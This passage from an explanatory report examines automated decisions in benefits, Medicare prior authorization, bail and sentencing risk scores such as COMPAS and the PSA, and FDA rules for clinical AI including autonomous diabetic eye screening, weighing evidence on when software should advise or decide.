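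A rule unrelated to machine learning then determined how much parents had to repay. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not document their whole share, the authority reclaimed the full year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment.

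A fraud team stopped payments to many parents as a group, regardless of their individual scores, because it suspected the childcare agencies they used. The national ombudsman examined one such agency in 2017 and found that the authority had treated 232 parents unfairly. Journalists, a few members of parliament and the parents' lawyers kept pressing for answers, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the following month.

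About 40,000 parents have been recognised as victims, and each can get at least €30,000. The count of victims covers everyone the tax authority treated unjustly, whether or not the model was involved, so it doesn't measure the model's errors. The clearest official finding about software came from the Dutch data protection authority, which fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for processing nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

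### Medicaid renewals that need no form

Letting software make the decision can also spare people trouble. States must regularly check whether Medicaid members still qualify, usually once a year, and many eligible people lose their insurance because a form goes to an old address or they don't return it in time. Federal rules therefore require states to try an automatic renewal first. The state's software checks data already available to it, such as wage records and files from other benefit programmes. If the data show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage and sends a notice. Otherwise, the state asks for more information and is not allowed to treat the lack of confirmation as proof that the person is ineligible.

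It makes sense to let the software approve renewals but not refuse them, because a wrong renewal costs public money until someone notices, while a missed renewal can leave a sick person uninsured. The stakes became clear after March 2023, when a pandemic rule that had kept people enrolled ended and states had to check whether more than 90 million members still qualified. Roughly 25 million lost coverage over the following year or so, about seven in ten of them for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form, and some of these no doubt still qualified.

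The automatic renewals caused part of the trouble. For example, a mother with two children might have an income of 150% of the federal poverty line in a state that covers adults up to 138% and children up to 200%. The data show that the children still qualify and the mother probably does not. The software should renew the children's coverage and send a form about the mother. In many states it tested the household as a unit, so it sent the form for all three if one member's eligibility was in doubt. If the mother did not return it, perhaps because she knew she earned too much, the children lost their insurance too.

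The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees both programmes, wrote to every state about the problem in August 2023. By September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported having it. They had to pause the affected terminations and restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people, many of them children. The fix was to make the automation more precise by assessing each person separately, because going back to forms for everyone would have cut off more eligible people.

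### Which fault did the harm

These systems failed for different reasons, so a fix for one would have done little for another. Suppose Centrelink had kept averaging but hired an official to check every Robodebt notice. The official would have confirmed that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, and the shop worker would still have been billed A$5,850. Better data on job dates would have helped the shop worker but not the casual worker. Requiring the agency to prove each debt would have protected both, because the official would have had to get payslips first. The average would then have been only a reason to ask someone a question. Centrelink instead reversed the burden of proof, which let the average decide the case.

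The burden of proof mattered in Michigan too, but the lack of review was a more serious fault there, because an employee who phoned the claimant could have learned that the questionnaire never arrived. In the Netherlands, officials did review the files but applied a harsh rule that the courts had endorsed, and an unbiased model would only have spread the harm more evenly.

Whether a rule is lawful and whether it is harmful are also separate questions. Robodebt's rule was unlawful in substance because the law required the agency to establish facts that an average could not. Arkansas's rule was unlawful because of how officials adopted it. The Dutch recovery rule ruined families for years while the highest court in the field regarded it as the law.

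Scale made the harm worse in all of these cases, though it caused none of the original errors. A clerk who misreads a rule harms the people in that clerk's files, whereas one mistake in a renewal program affected households in more than half the states. Call centres and tribunals could no longer handle the number of disputes. But a uniform error is easier to undo. Australia could cancel every debt based on income averaging with one decision, and CMS could order half a million people back onto Medicaid. Neither would have been possible if thousands of clerks had each made different mistakes.

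Financial incentives can also make a system err more often in one direction. The United States is now testing an arrangement that ties a reviewer's income directly to refusals. The governments in the cases above all wanted to save money, but none had done this.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get permission first. In January 2026, CMS began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Medicare's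 spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years.

A doctor who wants to give a steroid injection in Oklahoma sends the patient's records to Humata Health, the private company that handles reviews there. Its software quickly approves requests that meet the criteria. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told Tahir that 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval get an "immediate yes." That figure excludes requests that the data don't support. A clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval and send in the bill, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

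The regional contractors that process Medicare bills still formally approve or deny each claim. But in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the contractors must follow the determinations of the companies in the WISeR pilot, so the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to those companies. The health department had argued that the notice launching WISeR was only guidance, that its voluntary models do not alter anyone's rights and that coverage rules stay the same. GAO answered that doctors in the six states cannot avoid the companies' review, and that a new decision-maker that uses different methods and earns money differently could reach different results under the same rules.

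GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before the pilot began. It said the effects on coverage were still unclear, and it did not find that any company had wrongly refused care or that software was making the decisions. The authority to make those decisions moved from one set of private contractors to another. Whether the AI output is advisory depends on how the companies' clinicians use it.

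#### How refusals pay

The regional contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, while a WISeR company earns a share of the spending that its refusals prevent. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, pays for handling resubmissions, and loses the payment if the refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions and cuts payments to companies that are slow or inaccurate.

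Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and nothing for an approval. If it wrongly refuses a request and the patient wins an appeal, it must repay the $100, so apart from handling costs it earns the same as if it had approved the request. If the patient gives up, the company keeps the $100. Repayment therefore removes the profit only from wrongful refusals that patients successfully appeal.

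The quality score can do more, because it affects every payment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for records of the pilot, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose the company earns $100,000 from 1,000 justified refusals, and adding wrongful ones that nobody contests cuts its pay by 10%. Adding 50 would lower its earnings to $94,500, but adding 200 would raise them to $108,000. So a 10% cut can deter the company from adding a few wrongful refusals but fail to deter it from adding many. To prevent that, CMS has to rely on its power to withhold payment altogether or remove the company, and on audits good enough to show when to use it.

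#### What the letters and replies show

CMS soon used some of those powers. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when its limit was three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters on advance requests. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

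Genzeon took "full responsibility" and replied that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical review. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. After a member of Congress said that CMS had ordered a corrective action plan, Virtix told Healthcare Dive in June that it had not received one. By September, CMS had required a plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

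Late answers matter because patients go without treatment while they wait, as if their requests had been refused. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be finished in about two. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software would not be ready and that it planned to approve every request until it was. That plan would have allowed some wasteful treatment, but no patient would have waited in pain because the software was unfinished.

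The evidence on refusals is harder to interpret. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. The numbers may be high partly because CMS chose services it thought doctors were overusing, and some requests may have lacked documents. Doctors gave Tahir specific examples of errors. One patient needed a neck injection, but the refusal was about the middle of the back. A radiologist wrote four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. The doctors suspect that AI invented these details. Friese said he had not heard of any such errors, and a tired person could make them too. A clinician who compared the refusals with the files should have caught these errors, so they cast doubt on the clinicians' review even if AI did not cause them.

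The public records do not show how long clinicians spend on a case, how often they disagree with the software, or how many of the refused patients needed the treatment. In June, House Democrats asked CMS for the numbers of approvals, refusals and appeals. CMS says its model is meant to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". The letters do not prove that anyone permanently lost necessary treatment.

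The best measurement so far is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October. According to the summary in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), use of steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15% relative to other states in the first half of the year, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out barely changed, which is good evidence that the pilot caused the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter. The researchers could not tell whether the procedures that were not done would have been wasteful, and a company that refused requests at random could have produced a similar fall.

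In early December 2026 the WISeR pilot is still running. A House committee voted in June to bar federal money for it in a spending bill, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary funding law that left WISeR in place expires on 11 December, so opponents may try again in the next spending bill. EFF found a 2025 planning document about possibly adding more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. The official in charge of the pilot said in June that no changes to the list of services were under consideration.

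## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

In some of the benefits cases, software settled a claim before any official had seen it. In American criminal courts, a judge still decides who waits for trial in jail and how long a convicted person spends in prison. The judge may also have a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Whether that score is only advice depends on how judges use it.

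At a bail hearing, the judge decides whether someone the law presumes innocent can go home before trial, and on what conditions. That decision depends largely on predictions about whether the person will return to court and stay out of trouble. At sentencing, the judge must also decide what punishment the person deserves, which a prediction cannot determine.

### From a criminal record to a score

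The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail hearings, turns nine facts into three risk scores. The facts are the person's age and eight details of their charges, convictions, missed court dates and past incarceration. The PSA does not use race or gender. The scores cover the risk of missing court, of a new arrest, and of a new arrest for a violent crime.

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date from last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes the tool, publishes the points in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can work out his score for the risk of a new arrest.

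| Factor | His answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | 2 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 3 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Felony conviction | No | 0 |
| Convictions for violence | None | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | One | 1 |
| Past sentence to incarceration | No | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

The defendant's seven points convert to a 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If he were 23, he would have scored 4. The pending charge raises his score from 3 to 5, although no court has found him guilty of it. He also scores 4 for the risk of missing court and gets no flag for violence.

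The weights come from past cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the designers seem to have used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how strongly each fact was associated with each outcome. The designers then rounded the results to whole numbers.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* says each local system must write a policy that matches scores to release conditions. A man with the same scores could be released without supervision in one county and with it in another. The organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) says staff must report the three scores separately and never merge them into one. But a local policy can still combine them into a single recommendation, which may be what a busy judge notices.

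COMPAS, a commercial tool that corrections departments use to plan treatment and supervision, is harder to inspect because its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. Staff enter information from the person's criminal file and an interview, and the program produces scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Each score ranks the person against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a weighted sum, much like the PSA's.

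Both tools predict moderately well. The usual measure is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. If you pick one person who reoffended and one who did not, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the first a higher score. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including these two, in which AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means the tools rank the wrong person as riskier in roughly three pairs out of ten. The AUC does not show whether a tool is calibrated, and few studies check that.

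### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report put him at high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision.

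Eric Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS risk scores in his sentencing violated his right to due process. He objected that he could not check the secret formula, that the scores described a group instead of him, and that they took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 answers about his record in the COMPAS report and argue that other evidence outweighed the scores. It also thought that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women.

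The ruling lets judges consider a COMPAS score but not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the uses that the court approved. Judges may use scores to divert low-risk people from prison, but choosing whether to divert someone means choosing whether they go to prison. A defendant with a high score loses that chance of leniency, even if the judge never counts the score against him.

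Sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores must also carry a written list of the limits and five cautions:

- The developer has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
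- The developer designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, the only party that knew how COMPAS worked.

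### Whether a warning helps

Loomis's own case gives little reason for confidence. His judge's report contained a warning, but the judge cited the scores anyway. When Loomis appealed, the justices treated the warning as evidence that the judge knew the scores' limits. The judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which may be true, but neither Loomis nor an appeal court can test it.

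The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it looks, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and the judge's other reasons included Loomis's criminal history. A judge who sees 12 arrests on a defendant's record, forms a view and then finds it "reinforced" by a high score may have counted the same arrests twice. Almost any defendant with a high score will have a criminal record that the judge can cite as another reason for a harsh sentence.

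*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts about bail hearings, which typically lasted around five minutes. The judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased pressures such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Interviews cannot show how often this changed a result. They do suggest that judges can use a score to justify a decision whether or not they think the score is accurate, and that a warning about accuracy would not prevent this.

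The cautions are also hard to act on. A judge who learns that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7 or a 4. Knowing how many people in Wisconsin with that score reoffended, broken down by race, would help more. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who expected that, despite the ruling, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely.

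A trial could show whether the Wisconsin warning works by giving it to some judges and not to others, or by asking judges to write down a provisional sentence before they see the score. No such trial seems to exist, so the warning's effect is unknown.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Like a Wisconsin court, a European court would therefore have to work out whether the human assessment had a basis of its own.

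### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of the white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black ones.

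Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis, as the Wisconsin justices noted. It argued that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's data support this fairly well. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended.

Both descriptions of the scores were correct, and a hypothetical example shows how. A tool rates 2,000 people from two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of people rated high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low risk, so the tool is calibrated for each group. The groups differ only in their *base rate*, the share who reoffend overall.

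| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
| High rating | 500 | 250 |
| High rating and reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low rating | 500 | 750 |
| Low rating and reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| High rating among those who do not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Low rating among those who reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

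A harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to get a high rating as a harmless person in Group B. This follows from arithmetic, even if the designers have no prejudice at all. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of people with a high rating who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In a group of *N* people, *p*(1 − *m*)*N* reoffenders get a high rating. For each of them, (1 − *v*)/*v* harmless people get one too. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* harmless people in the group gives the false positive rate:

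false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For Group A, the false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%. If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ unless *v* is 1, meaning that everyone with a high rating reoffends. But calibration also requires a low rating to mean the same thing in both groups, and in that case this is possible only if the tool misses nobody who reoffends. So calibration and equal error rates can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

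A court could equalise these rates by treating the groups differently. Suppose it jails everyone with a high rating and wants to lower Group A's false positive rate to 14%. Without better information, it would have to release about 286 of the 500 people in Group A with a high rating, and about 171 of them would reoffend. It would also jail people in Group B while releasing people in Group A with the same rating.

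Northpointe's measure suits a judge who sees a rating and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who would not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being rated high risk anyway. A more accurate tool would narrow the gap between Black and white defendants, but choosing between the measures would still be a value judgement.

The base rates may also mislead. The studies usually count arrests or convictions, because nobody can count every crime. Suppose half of each group commit new crimes, and police catch 80% of the offenders in Group A but only 60% in Group B. The recorded rates would be 40% and 30%, as in the table, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how dangerous Group A is relative to Group B. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies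 of missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol.

If a high risk score automatically sent a defendant to jail, the gap in false positives would become a gap in wrongful detention. When judges decide, the gap can shrink or grow, depending on which defendants' scores they follow.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

To find out whether a judge or a tool predicts better, researchers need to know what each defendant would do if released. They can observe this only for people whom judges released, a limitation called the *selective labels* problem.

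Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge hears that 40 of them have threatened witnesses, which the tool does not record, and jails them. Of the 60 whom the judge releases, six commit a crime. A program that learns from the released group will put the risk at 10% for all 100 and may recommend releasing everyone. If half of the 40 jailed defendants would have committed crimes, releasing everyone would lead to 26 crimes, not the 10 the program predicted. The program would look better than the judge only because nobody could observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

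Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) tackled this problem in a study of bail decisions in New York City, where cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release many more people than others. When a lenient judge releases someone whom a strict judge would have jailed, researchers can see what that person does. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tried a range of assumptions about their risk.

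They then trained a machine-learning model and simulated what would have happened if its predictions had decided which defendants were released. Using the model could have cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either change could have been made while reducing racial disparities.

The judges' main weakness was with the riskiest defendants: they released those with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those at 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treated low-risk people more harshly when the charge was serious.

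This is the best evidence that binding output could improve bail decisions, but it comes from a simulation in which every judge follows the model's output. The result also depends on the model being built for the right goal. New York's law made that assumption fairly safe by limiting what judges could consider. But a judge who kept a parent out of jail for a child's sake would still look like a poor predictor of risk.

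### What bail judges did with the scores

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, point out that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Kentucky had used risk tools at bail hearings since the 1970s and made them mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. An evaluation in the first year would have greatly overstated the tool's lasting influence.

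The way a court presents a score can also affect what judges decide. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that adding recommendations changed Kentucky judges' decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on official advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

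Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a competitive election, judges who were running were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people. Their behaviour returned to normal afterwards, and rates of misconduct barely changed. The recommendations came closer to deciding cases during election season, although neither the law nor the software had changed.

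#### When judges override the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what people in jail would have done if released. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a judge who prefers to release more people will see more misconduct, however well the judge predicts.

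Judges who overrode the tool raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the tool at the same release rate. Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden its recommendations at random. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

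The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The study included only 62 judges, so the differences between the two groups are suggestive at best, but the range of skill is a problem for any rule that treats all judges alike.

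#### The randomized trial in Dane County

The study with the strongest design so far took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. A local formula turned the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit.

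| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Only the PSA chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 70% of cases even when the judge had not seen them. Seeing them raised the match rate by less than six percentage points and barely changed the overall use of cash bail. The housing office in the earlier example would need a similar comparison group, made up of cases decided without its software, to learn what the software contributes.

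Random assignment also helps with selective labels. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 750 in each. Of those released, 150 commit crimes in the half without the tool and 130 in the half with it. Because people were assigned at random, about the same number in each half would commit crimes if everyone went free. So with the tool, the judge must have detained about 20 more people who would have offended and 20 fewer who would not. The researchers can therefore measure the change in both kinds of error, although they never learn how many people the judge detained needlessly in total.

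In Dane County, neither kind of error changed significantly, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated risky.

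Letting the PSA decide alone would probably have made things worse. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, far more often than the judge imposed it, and would have required more bail from people who would have behaved well. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for missed court dates, the judge alone did better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. The data did not clearly favour the PSA at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

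The studies from New York and the mid-Atlantic city tested different things, so their findings may not contradict this one. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model from local data, while the PSA is a short checklist for use in many places. Both earlier studies also compared judges with a tool at similar release rates, whereas the Dane County comparison included the local formula's cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's. A more lenient cut-off might have removed many of the needless bail recommendations, but it might not have made the PSA better than the judge, because the stricter cut-off did not clearly catch more of the people who went on to offend.

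Evidence from other places is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The reviewers conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. This is consistent with the trial, but the recommendations in Kentucky and the elections show that the tools' influence can vary greatly by setting.

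### Why sentencing is different

When a judge releases a high-risk defendant on bail and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is usually a poor prediction. At sentencing, a judge may accept the prediction and still have good reason to depart from it, because a sentence can also depend on what the offender deserves, which COMPAS does not measure. The Wisconsin justices listed retribution as a purpose of a sentence, along with deterrence, rehabilitation and the removal of offenders from society, and quoted scholars who warn against using risk to give offenders "more time than they morally deserve".

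These aims conflicted in Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state began giving sentencing judges a risk score and recommending alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from the recommendations and that the score's influence declined over time. They estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people from prison, fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. That estimate assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so it is subject to the selective labels problem.

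Age explains part of the disagreement between judges and risk scores. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises their scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same burglary. Virginia's judges were more lenient towards young offenders than the scores suggested. Judged only by reoffending, this leniency would look like a mistake, although the judges may have understood the risk and decided that the offender deserved another chance.

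Judges using the same discretion also gave Black offenders longer sentences than the recommendations alone would explain, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect bias. Making the score binding would have removed that disparity between judge and tool, but also the leniency towards young offenders. A state could instead take age out of the score, which would bring the score closer to what judges think people deserve but make it worse at predicting who will reoffend.

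## AI that diagnoses or treats without a clinician's decision

Medicine is a good place to find out when software can decide a case alone, because doctors can often check whether a diagnosis was right. An eye specialist can do this with a better camera, for example, whereas no later event can show that an offender deserved a particular sentence. Since 2018, some American clinics have used software that diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor looking at the pictures. In Europe, a few products can report a normal X-ray or mammogram in the same way. Most medical software still only advises a clinician, and in the United States some of this advisory software is not regulated as a medical device.

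### When medical software counts as advice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps diagnose or treat disease is normally a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The agency issued this version on 29 January to replace one dated 6 January.

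To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

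The guidance illustrates the last criterion with two tools, one for cancer and one for depression. Both use a database of clinical studies to rank treatments for a patient. The cancer tool gives the doctor the full studies, shows how strong each one is and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression tool does not provide the full studies or identify the closest matches. The FDA would exempt the cancer tool and regulate the depression tool, even if their rankings were equally accurate.

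A doctor also needs time to check the software's output. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may escape regulation, but not if it estimates the risk for the next 24 hours, because the FDA expects automation bias to increase when a decision is urgent. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

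The criterion requires only that a doctor be able to check the output. The cancer tool would still be exempt if every doctor accepted its first choice without opening a study. Software that fails the criterion doesn't necessarily decide the case, since many regulated devices also leave the decision to a doctor. Software that analyses images is always a device, however easily a doctor could check it, so its makers have to satisfy a regulator whether the output advises or decides.

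### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the disease in ordinary doctors' offices. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to diagnose any disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

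Suppose a woman with diabetes and no eye symptoms visits her family doctor. A staff member with four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks whether the photographs show the right parts of the retina and are sharp and well exposed. If not, it prompts the staff member to retake them. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times. If the photographs are still too poor, the software gives no diagnosis. Withholding an answer in a particular case is called *abstention*.

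Once the photographs are good enough, separate detectors search them for the signs eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the results and applies a fixed threshold. Within seconds the clinic learns whether the software detected more than mild disease. If it did, the doctor refers the woman to an eye specialist. If not, she comes back for another screening in 12 months. If the software gave no result, a specialist should examine her eyes.

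Retinal screening software decides less than the phrase "autonomous diagnosis" suggests. A positive result works much like advice, because a specialist will examine the patient before anyone treats her. But a negative result decides the case, since a year may pass before anyone else looks at her retinas.

#### The pivotal trial

The FDA relied partly on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye before. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness, and three experienced readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's result. The trial judged the software against a diagnosis based on better images than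 its own.

The table covers the 852 people whom the Wisconsin readers could grade.

| Software's output | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Image quality insufficient | 10 | 23 |

After statistical adjustment, the software's *sensitivity* (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2%. Its *specificity* (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%. Both figures exclude the 33 people whose photographs were too poor to assess. If the software had given all of them a negative result, it would have missed 35 of the 208 people with the disease instead of 25.

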